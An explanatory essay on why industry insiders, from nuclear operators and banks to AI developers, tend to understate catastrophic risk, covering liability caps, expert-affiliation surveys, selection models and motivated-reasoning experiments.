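# Incentives for industry insiders and institutions to understate catastrophic risk

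## Who gains when a catastrophic risk is judged too low

Estimates of how likely a technology is to cause a disaster come mostly from the people who build it, run it or pay for it. Reactor companies calculate the odds of a meltdown, banks model their own worst losses, and AI developers test their own systems before release. This makes sense because they have the data and the skill, but many of them would lose money, position or a life's work if the estimated risk were high. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied how these incentives affect the estimates in industries from nuclear power to tobacco, and much of their disagreement is about how much of the error is deliberate.

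An *insider* is a person or organization whose income, career or standing depends on the technology in question. Insiders include a plant's owners, engineers and lenders, as well as a government agency whose job is to promote the technology. A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of a rare event that would do far more harm than those who cause it could pay for. *Understatement* means presenting a risk as lower than the speaker's available evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes the figure. A disaster therefore doesn't prove that somebody understated the risk, since events with odds of 1 in 1,000 do happen, and a record without disasters doesn't show that the stated odds were right.

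Understatement can be a lie, a selective report or a sincere error. Large building projects provide clear examples because the final bill can be compared with the forecast. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, count the first budget of the Sydney Opera House as deception. The state premier publicised a figure of seven million Australian dollars to get the building approved before an election, and it eventually cost 102 million. The architect's son later said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. For sincere error, they cite psychology students who gave "realistic" dates for finishing a thesis and then took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. The students had nobody to deceive and nothing to gain. Selective reporting is harder to identify because every statement in a report may be true even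 if it omits a failed test or nobody ordered an analysis that might have been unwelcome. "The system encourages people to focus on the benefits," one interviewee told the researchers, adding that few people had looked hard at the quality of risk analysis.

The three can look identical from outside. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that honest optimism explains most of the bias in small projects, while deliberate misstatement explains most of it in big ones that top managers watch closely. This claim is about budgets, and whether it also applies to disasters depends partly on how quickly people find out they were wrong.

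### The payoff gap

Let b be an insider's yearly gain from going ahead, p the yearly probability of disaster, and c the insider's loss if it happens. An insider who goes by average outcomes will want to proceed when b > p × c. Society should want the activity to proceed when B > p × C, where B is everybody's gain and C is everybody's loss. The probability is the same in both expressions, but C can exceed everything the insider has to lose, which is the most that c can be.

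A hypothetical firm has $1 billion in assets and earns $20 million a year from a plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. For simplicity, customers in this example could buy the same product elsewhere at the same price, so the plant's profit is its whole benefit to society.

| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss in a disaster | at most $1 billion | $100 billion |
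| Expected loss per year | at most $1 million | $100 million |
| Balance per year | at least +$19 million | −$80 million |
| Closing pays when the yearly risk is above | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |

A firm free to decide for itself would run the plant even if it knew the exact odds, so nothing in the table requires anyone to misstate them. The firm gains from a low estimate when somebody else, such as a regulator, has to agree. A regulator who knew the odds would close the plant, because the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and the regulator would accept no more than 1 in 5,000. The firm would lose the plant if it reported the true risk, but would keep an expected $19 million a year if it reported 1 in 6,000 and the regulator believed it. An error of that size is easy to make and hard to expose when nobody at the plant has ever seen the event.

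Firms underspend on safety for the same reason. A device that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year in expected damage but save the firm only $500,000, so a firm that considered only its own finances would pay no more than $500,000 a year for it. The firm would also have little reason to commission a study showing that the device was necessary.

The example depends on its assumption about benefits. If the plant were worth $150 million a year to the public, society would also want it open at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the firm would lose nothing by giving an honest estimate. The firm is tempted to understate the risk only when the true risk falls between the level at which society would want the plant closed and the level at which the firm would. In the example, the firm's level is a hundred times society's.

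The economist Shavell (1986) worked out the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full for harm a court has found it liable for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000. Such people take up dangerous activities too readily and then take too little care. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The lack of care is less severe where the law makes a firm pay only for carelessness, because proper care then removes the liability altogether.

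Shavell also showed that judgment-proof parties have little incentive to insure. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. This affects risk estimates as well as compensation, because an insurer is one of the few outsiders that stand to lose money if they get the probability wrong, and the firms with the widest payoff gap are the least likely to buy insurance.

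### Limited liability, legal caps and rescue

Company law sets the first ceiling on c. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, and a parent company can place its most dangerous work in a subsidiary. Decent evidence shows that this changes behaviour. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the effects of a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the firms invested less in pollution control; output did not explain the rise. By contrast, a 2001 Texas law made oil and gas drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially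 after the law and that they produced less.

Both studies measured what firms did about pollution, which occurs often enough to count, but not what firms said about the risk. They support the claim that firms take less care when c is lower. The claim that firms also state lower risks is an inference from the incentive.

The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. The general view at the time was that nobody would build commercial reactors without such a limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site has $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the operators of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and these payments total $15.5 billion, or $16.3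 billion with a 5% surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay for further damage. The $500 million and $158 million figures were still in force on 13 August 2026, according to the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated text of its regulations. The government can bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065.

The owner of a single reactor that melts down would owe about $166 million towards the public's losses, in instalments over several years, whether the damage was $20 billion or $200 billion. It would owe the same if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. The owner would also lose the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* adds that each site must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the site. So c in the formula is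 well above $166 million, but it is still small compared with the damage from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which the Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts at more than $90 billion. Liability for a comparable American accident, with three reactors releasing radiation at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Supporters of the Act can reasonably reply that a bankrupt utility pays its victims very little, while Price-Anderson guarantees them up to $16 billion from owners who must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Neighbours of the billion-dollar firm in the example would do far better under such a scheme than under unlimited liability. No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million. The pool is good at providing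 money for victims, but it does much less to make the owner who judges the risk take the size of the loss into account, especially as owners pay nothing for the second layer until after an accident.

Other liability ceilings are lower. American reactors under 100 megawatts, including some of the new small designs, have a total limit of $560 million. Argentina's operators are liable for $80 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), with unlimited public funds available once the insurance runs out. Lenders want protection as well. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times story, reports that a plan for reactors in Tennessee and Alabama ran into trouble because the Japanese side feared that its lenders might have to pay for a meltdown. American officials had promised orally that they would not,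 but nobody had yet put the promise into legal form. Lenders who ask for such a promise need not think a meltdown likely, but once they have it, they have less reason to find out how likely one is.

Insiders can also count on public money that no law promises them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the economists' term "charity hazard" for this. A government cannot credibly commit to letting a vital industry collapse or leaving disaster victims without relief, so firms can take risks on the assumption that the state will cover the worst losses. Banks before 2008 are the usual example.

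Even very wealthy companies can pay only a limited amount in damages. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, found little ordinary judgment-proofness (inability to pay damages in full) among the major AI developers, several of which have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout tested for a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The same companies would be unable to pay in full for a loss in the trillions.

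The individuals who write the estimates gain and lose differently from the firm. A manager who shelves a project on safety grounds suffers for it this year, through a missed target or a lost promotion. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and the manager stays in the post for four years, he or she has a 99.6% chance of moving on before any disaster. Many employees of AI companies hold shares, which give them a stake in the firm's gains but limit their loss to the value of the shares.

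### Why experience corrects the estimate so slowly

Experience does little to correct misjudgments of rare disasters. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, the chance of working there for 30 years without one is 0.999^30, or 97%. If the annual risk is 1 in 5,000, the chance is 99.4%. Because a disaster-free career is almost equally likely in either case, someone who retires after one has learned almost nothing about whether the plant's risk was above or below the regulator's limit.

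People can learn about the risk faster from a whole industry than from a single plant, because a hundred such plants running for 30 years would have three disasters on average and only a 5% chance of none. But this helps only if people at each plant accept accidents at the others as evidence about their own plant.

Slow feedback also makes persistent understatement of a rare risk weak evidence of dishonesty. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) rejects sincere optimism as the main cause of low cost estimates, because honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes and become more accurate. That argument is strong for construction, where one study of major projects in 20 countries found overruns in nine out of ten. But a reactor engineer or a banker may never see the event that would prove an estimate wrong, so a sincere error about a catastrophe can go uncorrected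 for their whole life.

### Forces that push the other way

Insiders know more than outsiders, and sometimes they know that the danger is small. An outsider who has never seen the cooling system may overestimate the chance that it will fail, and a low estimate from the people who maintain it can be correct. Some insiders would also be the first to die in an accident. Reactor operators and laboratory staff work where the accident would happen, and no cap on liability protects them from radiation or infection. Trout points out that people have a baseline reason to be careful wherever an accident would hurt them physically. That reason is weaker for shareholders who live far away.

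Some insiders, including insurers, safety engineers and makers of protective equipment, do better when customers take a danger seriously. Their estimates may be too high, and deserve as much suspicion as those of insiders who profit from low ones.

The strongest restraint may be the fear that one accident will end the whole industry. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. American reactor owners had already realised after Three Mile Island that they were, in a phrase Trout quotes, "hostages of each other". They set up an industry body to police one another and, after a long effort, it substantially raised safety standards, backed by federal regulators. In the formula, this fear adds the firm's entire future to c.

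Fear of a bad reputation gives nuclear plant owners a reason to withhold damaging information as well as to prevent accidents. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information began to come out about the operator's running of the plant and the manufacturer's quality control. Other nuclear plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly out of court.

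## How experts' risk judgments differ by employer

If an employer's stake affects what its experts believe, people with the same training should judge the same danger differently depending on who pays them. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested this by asking scientists in industry, universities and government the same questions. On most questions, the industry scientists are the least worried. The gap ranges from about 10 to 60 percentage points, and it is much easier to demonstrate than to explain.

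Researchers use the term *affiliation bias* for systematic differences in risk judgments between experts with different types of employer. The term is slightly misleading, because a gap between two groups doesn't show which of them is wrong. Most of the questions experts were asked concern cancer and pollution, so the answers are only indirect evidence about how experts judge rare disasters.

### Animal tests and cancer

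Regulators rely heavily on animal tests because nobody can deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen. In *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace hazards) in the New York and Cincinnati areas and in North Carolina. Lynn asked them whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in laboratory animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans.

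In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic asked 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology whether, if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be "reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in two later surveys. For *Intuitive Toxicology II* (1995), they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology and got 150 replies. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), they wrote to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and got 312.

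| Survey | Statement | Industry: agree | Universities: agree | Government: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn, US | Animal carcinogens pose a risk to humans | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| Kraus and colleagues, US | Cancer in animals makes cancer in humans reasonably sure | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Slovic and colleagues, Canada | Same | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Slovic and colleagues, Britain | Same | 30% | 39% | 35% |
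| Slovic and colleagues, Canada | An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Slovic and colleagues, Britain | Same | 52% | 37% | 50% |

The gap among toxicologists shrank with each survey. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so chance alone could produce a 16-point difference between industry and universities. The 10-point difference in Britain is also within the margin of error. Neither result is convincing on its own, but both are in the same direction as the American one.

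The last two rows of the table show that British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general more than academics did, but trusted them less once a test had found cancer. Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic describe the same reversal among the Americans in a short version of the 1992 article, where they use the term "affiliation bias". Someone who thought animals were a poor guide to human risk would distrust the tests in both cases, so some experts seem to have been judging the method by its results.

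Industry toxicologists may also have scientific reasons to trust animal tests less when the question is about cancer. In the British survey, 86% of all respondents thought that animal cancer studies overstate human risk because very high doses do damage that low doses don't. A toxicologist can consistently trust animal tests in general but distrust their cancer findings. Government toxicologists, who had no product to defend, also became less trusting when asked about cancer. Their agreement fell by 12 points in Canada and 15 in Britain, compared with 26 and 22 among industry toxicologists. So perhaps only 14 points of the industry drop in Canada and 7 in Britain are specific to industry.

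The evidence is ambiguous enough to allow such differences. The Canadian and British toxicologists also graded four real animal studies of a chemical identified only as "Chemical B" for signs that it caused cancer. Only eight in each country agreed with the official American panel on all four.

Lynn also found a wide gap on whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Someone who believes in thresholds can accept some exposure as safe. Among scientists in industry, 80% believed in them, compared with 37% in government. At the time, a National Academy of Sciences committee had found no conclusive evidence either way. Yet the industry scientists did not simply speak for their employers, since 89% favoured reducing cancer risks even if prices rose as a result.

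### Nuclear waste and behavioural tests

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared how 1,011 scientists and engineers judged the risks of nuclear energy and its waste. Those in universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk than those who worked as business consultants, in private research laboratories or for federal organisations. The split was therefore not between business and government, and it held across fields of research. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes what appears to be the same sample, drawn from members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico. Both states had large federal nuclear sites, so a federal employee there could well be an insider, while a state employee worked for a government that had to live with the waste.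 "Government scientist" means something different in surveys about chemicals, where the government is mostly the regulator.

The largest recent gaps concern tests of whether pollutants change behaviour, such as how a fish swims or feeds. In 2023, Ford, Ågerstrand and colleagues surveyed members of 18 scientific societies for *Perceptions about the use of behavioral (eco)toxicology to protect human health* (2025), receiving 166 replies from 27 countries. Nearly everyone agreed that contaminants can affect wildlife behaviour, including 94% of those in industry. But while 80% of academics and 91% of government scientists thought regulators should consider behavioural tests when judging a chemical's risk, only 30% of those in industry did. Similarly, 76% of academics, 68% of government scientists and 30% of those in industry considered behavioural experiments reliable. The sample included 79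 academics, 34 government scientists and 46 people from industry, so chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

Industry has a financial reason to resist extra safety tests. Regulators usually base a chemical's safe limit on the most sensitive test available, so an extra test can lower the limit but never raise it. In the University of Portsmouth's *New research exposes divide between industry scientists and academic scientists* (2025), Ford said industry seemed to fear higher costs and "effects they'd rather not have to address".

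But Ford and colleagues did not measure motives, and some of the industry scientists' objections have support. Those scientists complained of variable results and the lack of a link between a change in behaviour and harm to a whole population. Ford and colleagues cite a review of 814 studies of anxiety tests on mice, which found that only two of 17 common test methods reliably detected the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. Academics also have a stake, since two-thirds of those who replied had worked with behavioural tests and might welcome a rule that made such tests compulsory.

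### Selection, influence or knowledge

Three things could produce these gaps. People who already think a technology is safe may be more likely to work on it (*self-selection*). The job may change what people believe, through pay, colleagues or *motivated reasoning*, in which people's sincere judgments shift towards the conclusions they want. Or people in different jobs may know different things. In Canada, for example, the industry toxicologists had more experience of product testing and of work with humans, while the academics had done more laboratory research and less risk assessment.

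The remedy depends on why insiders and outsiders judge the risk differently. If the difference comes from who chooses to work there, protecting staff from commercial pressure will do little, and the employer needs opinions from people who would never have applied. If the job changes people's beliefs, that protection should help. If insiders know more, outsiders ought to move their estimates towards those of insiders.

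Researchers could test for selection by surveying students before they choose an employer and again some years later. If selection alone explains the gap, it should exist before they start work and not grow afterward. If jobs change beliefs, the same person's risk estimate should fall after joining an employer and perhaps recover after leaving. Randomly assigning scientists to employers would distinguish these explanations, but few would agree to it. To test whether differences in knowledge explain the gap, researchers could give everyone the same information and see whether the gap closes, or score each group's predictions against what later happens. Scoring predictions hardly works for disasters expected once in a thousand years.

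Each respondent to the surveys above answered only once, after taking the job. Comparing the Chemical B answers by employer would at least compare judgments of the same data, though respondents might still differ in years of experience.

The behavioural-test survey allows a rough check on whether knowledge explains the differences between employers. Of the respondents who had worked with such tests, 76% called them reliable, compared with 42% of those who had not. More academics than industry scientists had worked with them, by 67% to 40%. If only this experience mattered, the gap between academics and industry scientists on reliability would be (0.67 − 0.40) × (76 − 42), or about 9 points. The actual gap was 46 points. Government scientists are an even better comparison, because only 48% of them had used the tests, not many more than in industry, but they were three times as likely as industry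 scientists to want regulators to consider them. Having ever used a test is a crude measure of knowledge, but most of the 46-point gap must come from something else.

Sex also predicts the answers. Among the British toxicologists, women were more likely than men to rate 27 of 29 hazards as a moderate or high risk, and they made up 38% of the academics who replied but only 23% of those in industry. But even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call something a serious risk, this difference in the share of women would create a gap of only 3 points between universities and industry.

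Worldview may matter more than employer. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values and ideology influence scientists' views of risk most at the limits of their expertise. Believing that nuclear power plants are dangerous was one of four things that predicted whether a Canadian toxicologist saw Chemical B as a carcinogen, although that belief is unrelated to the chemical's effects in rats. In Lynn's sample, 63% of those who believed in thresholds and disclosed their vote had backed Ronald Reagan in 1980, compared with under a third of those who did not believe in them. Most of the industry scientists had voted for Reagan.

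The gap between employers remained after Lynn adjusted for age, region, religion and family background. Politics is harder to adjust for, because doing so could remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If conservatives choose industry, their politics is part of how selection works, and if years in industry make people conservative, it is part of how the job influences them.

### How honest experts can sort themselves into a low estimate

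Selection can produce a large gap between experts at different employers even when nobody changes their judgment to suit an employer. Suppose many experts honestly estimate the chance that a technology will cause a disaster, and their estimates scatter around 1%. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of an estimate, so 1% is x = −2 and 0.1% is x = −3. Assume x follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of the experts then give an estimate between 0.1% and 10%.

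If only people whose estimate is below 1% are willing to work on the technology, the staff come from the lower half of the distribution. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations below the centre, so the average x among the staff is −2.80. That corresponds to a risk of 10^−2.80, or about 0.16%, which is about a sixth of the 1% for the whole field. This 0.16% is a geometric mean, the usual average for figures that differ by multiples.

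How much lower the staff's figure comes out depends on who is put off:

| Who takes the job | Share of all experts | Geometric mean among staff | Compared with the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1% | the same |
| Those below 10% | 84% | 0.52% | 2 times lower |
| Those below 1% | 50% | 0.16% | 6 times lower |
| Those below 0.1% | 16% | 0.03% | 33 times lower |

Real sorting is surely messier, since people also choose jobs for pay or location. The second row probably better represents an industry that deters only the most alarmed people.

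The effect of selection depends as much on how widely experts disagree as on the cut-off. If the standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 1, so that two-thirds of the experts were within a factor of two of 1%, hiring only the lower half would reduce the average by a factor of just 1.7. Selection therefore has little effect where good data keep experts' estimates close together, and the most effect for rare disasters, where experts can't use experience to correct their estimates.

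Each employee in this model gives an honest estimate based on the evidence. If the true risk is 1%, the staff's collective estimate is still too low by a factor of six, and they will have trouble noticing the error. A new engineer who finds that all their colleagues put the risk below 1% may take this as confirmation, even though the people with higher estimates turned the job down. The model does not show that 1% is right, however. If the people with low estimates understood the technology better, the staff's figure would be more accurate.

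### When the worried join

The same arithmetic works in reverse for an organisation that people join because they fear the technology. If only those who put the risk above 1% join, the geometric mean of their estimates is about 6%, counting the model's few estimates above 100% as 100%. The geometric means of the two halves of the profession would then differ almost fortyfold, even though everyone reported their estimates honestly.

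A survey of American scientists comes close to this situation. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) compares 872 staff of four national laboratories, two of which work on nuclear weapons, with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has campaigned on nuclear safety since 1969. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. The survey responses were apparently more than a decade old when this paper appeared, because *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994) reports on samples the same size as the study's original ones.

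Among the laboratory staff, 70% thought that radiation does minimal harm below some threshold dose, compared with 48% of the Union's members. For setting safety standards, 36% of the members wanted to assume that low doses are disproportionately dangerous, compared with 17% of the staff. Membership of the Union is not a job, so pay is unlikely to explain its members' greater caution. Selection is a natural explanation, but Barke and colleagues also mention the influence of peers. The two groups also differed in training, with life scientists, who tend to see more nuclear risk, making up 29% of the Union's sample and 4% of the laboratories'.

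In 2005, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the case had strengthened for a third view, that harm is proportional to dose with no threshold. Only 12% of the laboratory staff and 21% of the Union's members had picked that view as the most likely. Most laboratory staff with an opinion (53%) wanted standards to assume more danger than they themselves believed there was, about the same share as in the Union.

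A company, such as an AI developer, might also hire engineers who think its product is safe and safety staff who joined because they think it is dangerous. Its average risk estimate could then look unremarkable even if its departments' estimates differed by a factor of forty, and the figure the company published would depend on which department wrote the report.

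## How sincere beliefs shift toward what pays

An engineer who joins a reactor company with no firm view on whether its plant is safe may be convinced ten years later that it is. Motivated reasoning can explain this change, but self-selection can't, because the change came after hiring. Experimenters can test for motivated reasoning by randomly assigning people a side to argue, then checking whether their private beliefs shift toward that side. They usually do, though the effect is smaller outside the laboratory.

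### How a wish becomes a belief

People can't simply decide to believe that a reactor is safe. Wanting to believe it can sway them only by affecting how they collect and handle evidence, which can happen at several stages.

The first way beliefs shift is through the search for evidence. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) cites studies in which some people avoided taking a test for a serious disease, which left them with no result to explain away.

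When people then inspect the evidence they have found, they tend to accept a welcome result after a quick look and search an unwelcome one for flaws, much as the industry toxicologists trusted animal tests less when the tests found cancer. This bias can affect even simple counting. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, recall a classic study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each university's students counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did.

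People also misremember evidence they have already received. In another study that Schwardmann and colleagues cite, managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident.

Finally, people choose when to stop looking. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a faulty valve 20% of the time, and that repeated tests err independently. An engineer who tests each valve once will approve 20% of the faulty ones. A second engineer accepts any pass but repeats a failed test up to twice, in case the equipment was at fault, and will approve 49% of the faulty valves (1 − 0.8³). Neither engineer has rigged a test, and the second can truthfully claim to have done more testing.

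### Guessing a judge's award

The best-known experiments on the subject use a lawsuit. Babcock and colleagues paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 suit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. All the students read the same 27 pages of evidence, then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading those pages. They earned money or course credit for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560.

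In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, which lowered their course grades, yet 35% of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour.

An earlier version of the experiment varied only when people learned which side they were on. Those who knew before they read the file settled less often than those who found out afterwards. Both groups had the same stake when they negotiated, so the bias must have arisen largely during the reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

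That result has held up only in part. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and found a much smaller effect on settlements. Their statistical comparison favored there being no effect, but they judged the replication successful because its results went in the same direction as the original's. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect on the two sides' predictions of the award fell from 0.93 standard deviations in the original to 0.39 in the replication. The direction of the effect is believable, but it is probably smaller than first reported.

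Babcock and colleagues also reduced the bias by having each student in another 23 pairs list the weaknesses in his or her own case before guessing. The gap between the guesses fell to $4,676, and only 4% of the pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, merely telling people about the bias had no effect. People who were told expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

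### Debaters who come to believe their side

Laboratory subjects have little experience of arguing a case and little reason to care about it. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where skilled debaters compete for status and organisers assign sides at random. The survey covered 19 motions, such as whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement.

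Debaters learned their side 15 minutes before speaking. Just before they spoke, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For the motion on free movement, one statement concerned the share of British respondents in a 2018 poll who saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free area. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

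| Gap between the two sides, in percentage points | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that favour the motion | 7 | 5 |
| Confidence that the motion's supporters will win elsewhere | 6 | 8 |

Debaters learned from an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and could list more of them afterwards, but the gaps did not close. In a final survey on the second day of the two online tournaments, 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate and only a small one after it.

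The search for arguments was partly the cause. While preparing, debaters came up with almost one more argument on average for their own side than for the other, and they didn't fully allow for this when judging the case. The imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs.

These effects are about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. A seven-point gap centred on 55% means that one side's odds are about a third higher than the other's. A similar shift in the estimated odds of a rare disaster would lower them from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 1,300, a far smaller change than the sixfold reduction that selection produced in the earlier example. But debaters prepare a case for fifteen minutes and drop it the next day, while an insider may defend the same technology for decades. No experiment has run long enough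 to show whether the effect keeps growing.

### Advice that stays biased after the bonus has gone

Removing a payment may not restore the judgment it distorted. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) describes an experiment in which advisers recommended one of three investments to a client who knew nothing about them. The researchers designed the riskiest option so that few people would want it. More than half of the advisers who were offered a small bonus for recommending it did so, compared with almost none of the others.

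The advisers then chose an investment for themselves, with no bonus for anyone. Just under 10% of those who had never had a bonus picked the riskiest option, compared with almost three times that share of those who had. When they all advised a second client, again without a bonus, 30% of the advisers who had previously had one still recommended the risky option, while the others almost never did.

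Chen and Gesche argue that advisers who change their advice as soon as the bonus ends are in effect admitting that they gave it for the money, and that people who dislike that thought persuade themselves the risky option was good all along. The advisers' choices for themselves are the strongest evidence that they were sincere, because a cynic would have taken the bonus and then invested differently. However, the experiment had only 99 participants, and many of the paid advisers dropped the risky option once the bonus was gone.

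Real financial advisers seem to behave similarly. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study in which advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds that paid them commissions. If the pattern extends to safety, an engineer who leaves a reactor company to work for its regulator may keep the company's view of the risk even after the company stops paying them.

### Rewards for accuracy, experience and feedback

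If people believe what suits them, they should do so less when mistakes are expensive. Schwardmann and colleagues tested this at the online tournaments by raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros on randomly chosen questions. The gap in factual beliefs stayed at about 8 points. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but there were so few observations that chance could explain the drop. Earlier experiments had also given mixed results.

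Even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to correct themselves. Their chance of winning it was 65%, compared with 69% for the competition's adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. The bias therefore cost a debater about 2 euros per question. Larger penalties might work better, but only for errors that are discovered.

Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study which found that rewarding accuracy narrows the gaps between partisans' answers in political surveys. One possible explanation is that some respondents had knowingly given wrong answers to support their party. If so, rewards may be better at exposing insincere answers than at correcting sincere but mistaken beliefs.

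The gap in factual beliefs was 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience, compared with 10 among the rest. But the more experienced debaters were just as biased in their confidence in their assigned side. Adjudicators, who were mostly veterans of the same competitions, predicted the size of the confidence effect almost exactly, so the bias persists even though the debating community knows about it.

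Clear feedback should do more to correct self-serving beliefs, but only if people accept it as feedback on their own judgment. Babcock and colleagues suspect that litigants would need to lose many cases before they blamed their own expectations rather than unfair judges.

### When colleagues' denial makes the truth harder to face

The economist Roland Bénabou's 2013 model of groupthink explains how denial can spread through an organisation without anyone putting pressure on dissenters. The model assumes that people suffer from expecting a loss as well as from the loss itself. Ignoring a warning therefore brings some relief, but people who do so fail to protect themselves.

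In a simplified version, let A be the loss that an employee could avoid by acting on a warning, for instance by selling shares in the firm. Let L be the loss that will hit the employee anyway because of what colleagues do. Someone who faces the truth dreads L, and s measures how much that dread hurts for each dollar of expected loss. Denial removes the dread but costs A. The employee is therefore better off in denial when

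s × L > A.

Suppose s is 0.5 and A is $20,000. If colleagues heed the warning, the firm changes course and the employee's unavoidable loss is only $10,000. The dread is then equivalent to $5,000, so the employee does better to face the facts and save $20,000. If colleagues ignore the warning, the firm continues towards ruin and the unavoidable loss is $100,000. The dread is then equivalent to $50,000, which outweighs the $20,000 saving, so denial is more comfortable. The same firm with the same evidence can therefore end up with either widespread realism or widespread denial.

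Denial spreads in this way only when it harms other people. If colleagues' excessive optimism makes them work harder on a merely mediocre project, everyone gains from the extra work, the truth becomes easier to bear, and L falls. The model also implies that denial passes down a hierarchy, because subordinates depend more on their leaders' decisions than leaders do on theirs.

A shareholder with limited liability, or an employee who could easily find another job, has a small L and therefore little need for self-deception. The payoff gap gives such people the clearest motive to mislead others knowingly. Sincere denial should be most common among those who would lose their savings and careers if the firm failed.

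### Whether Wall Street insiders knew

Bénabou's model is theoretical, and evidence from a real catastrophe is harder to get because insiders' public statements may not match their beliefs. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, avoided this problem by studying the homes that finance workers bought for themselves. American house prices in 20 large urban areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%, setting off the financial crisis. Bankers might sell bad mortgage investments to earn a bonus, but they had no such incentive to buy overpriced homes for themselves, so these purchases are better evidence of what they believed.

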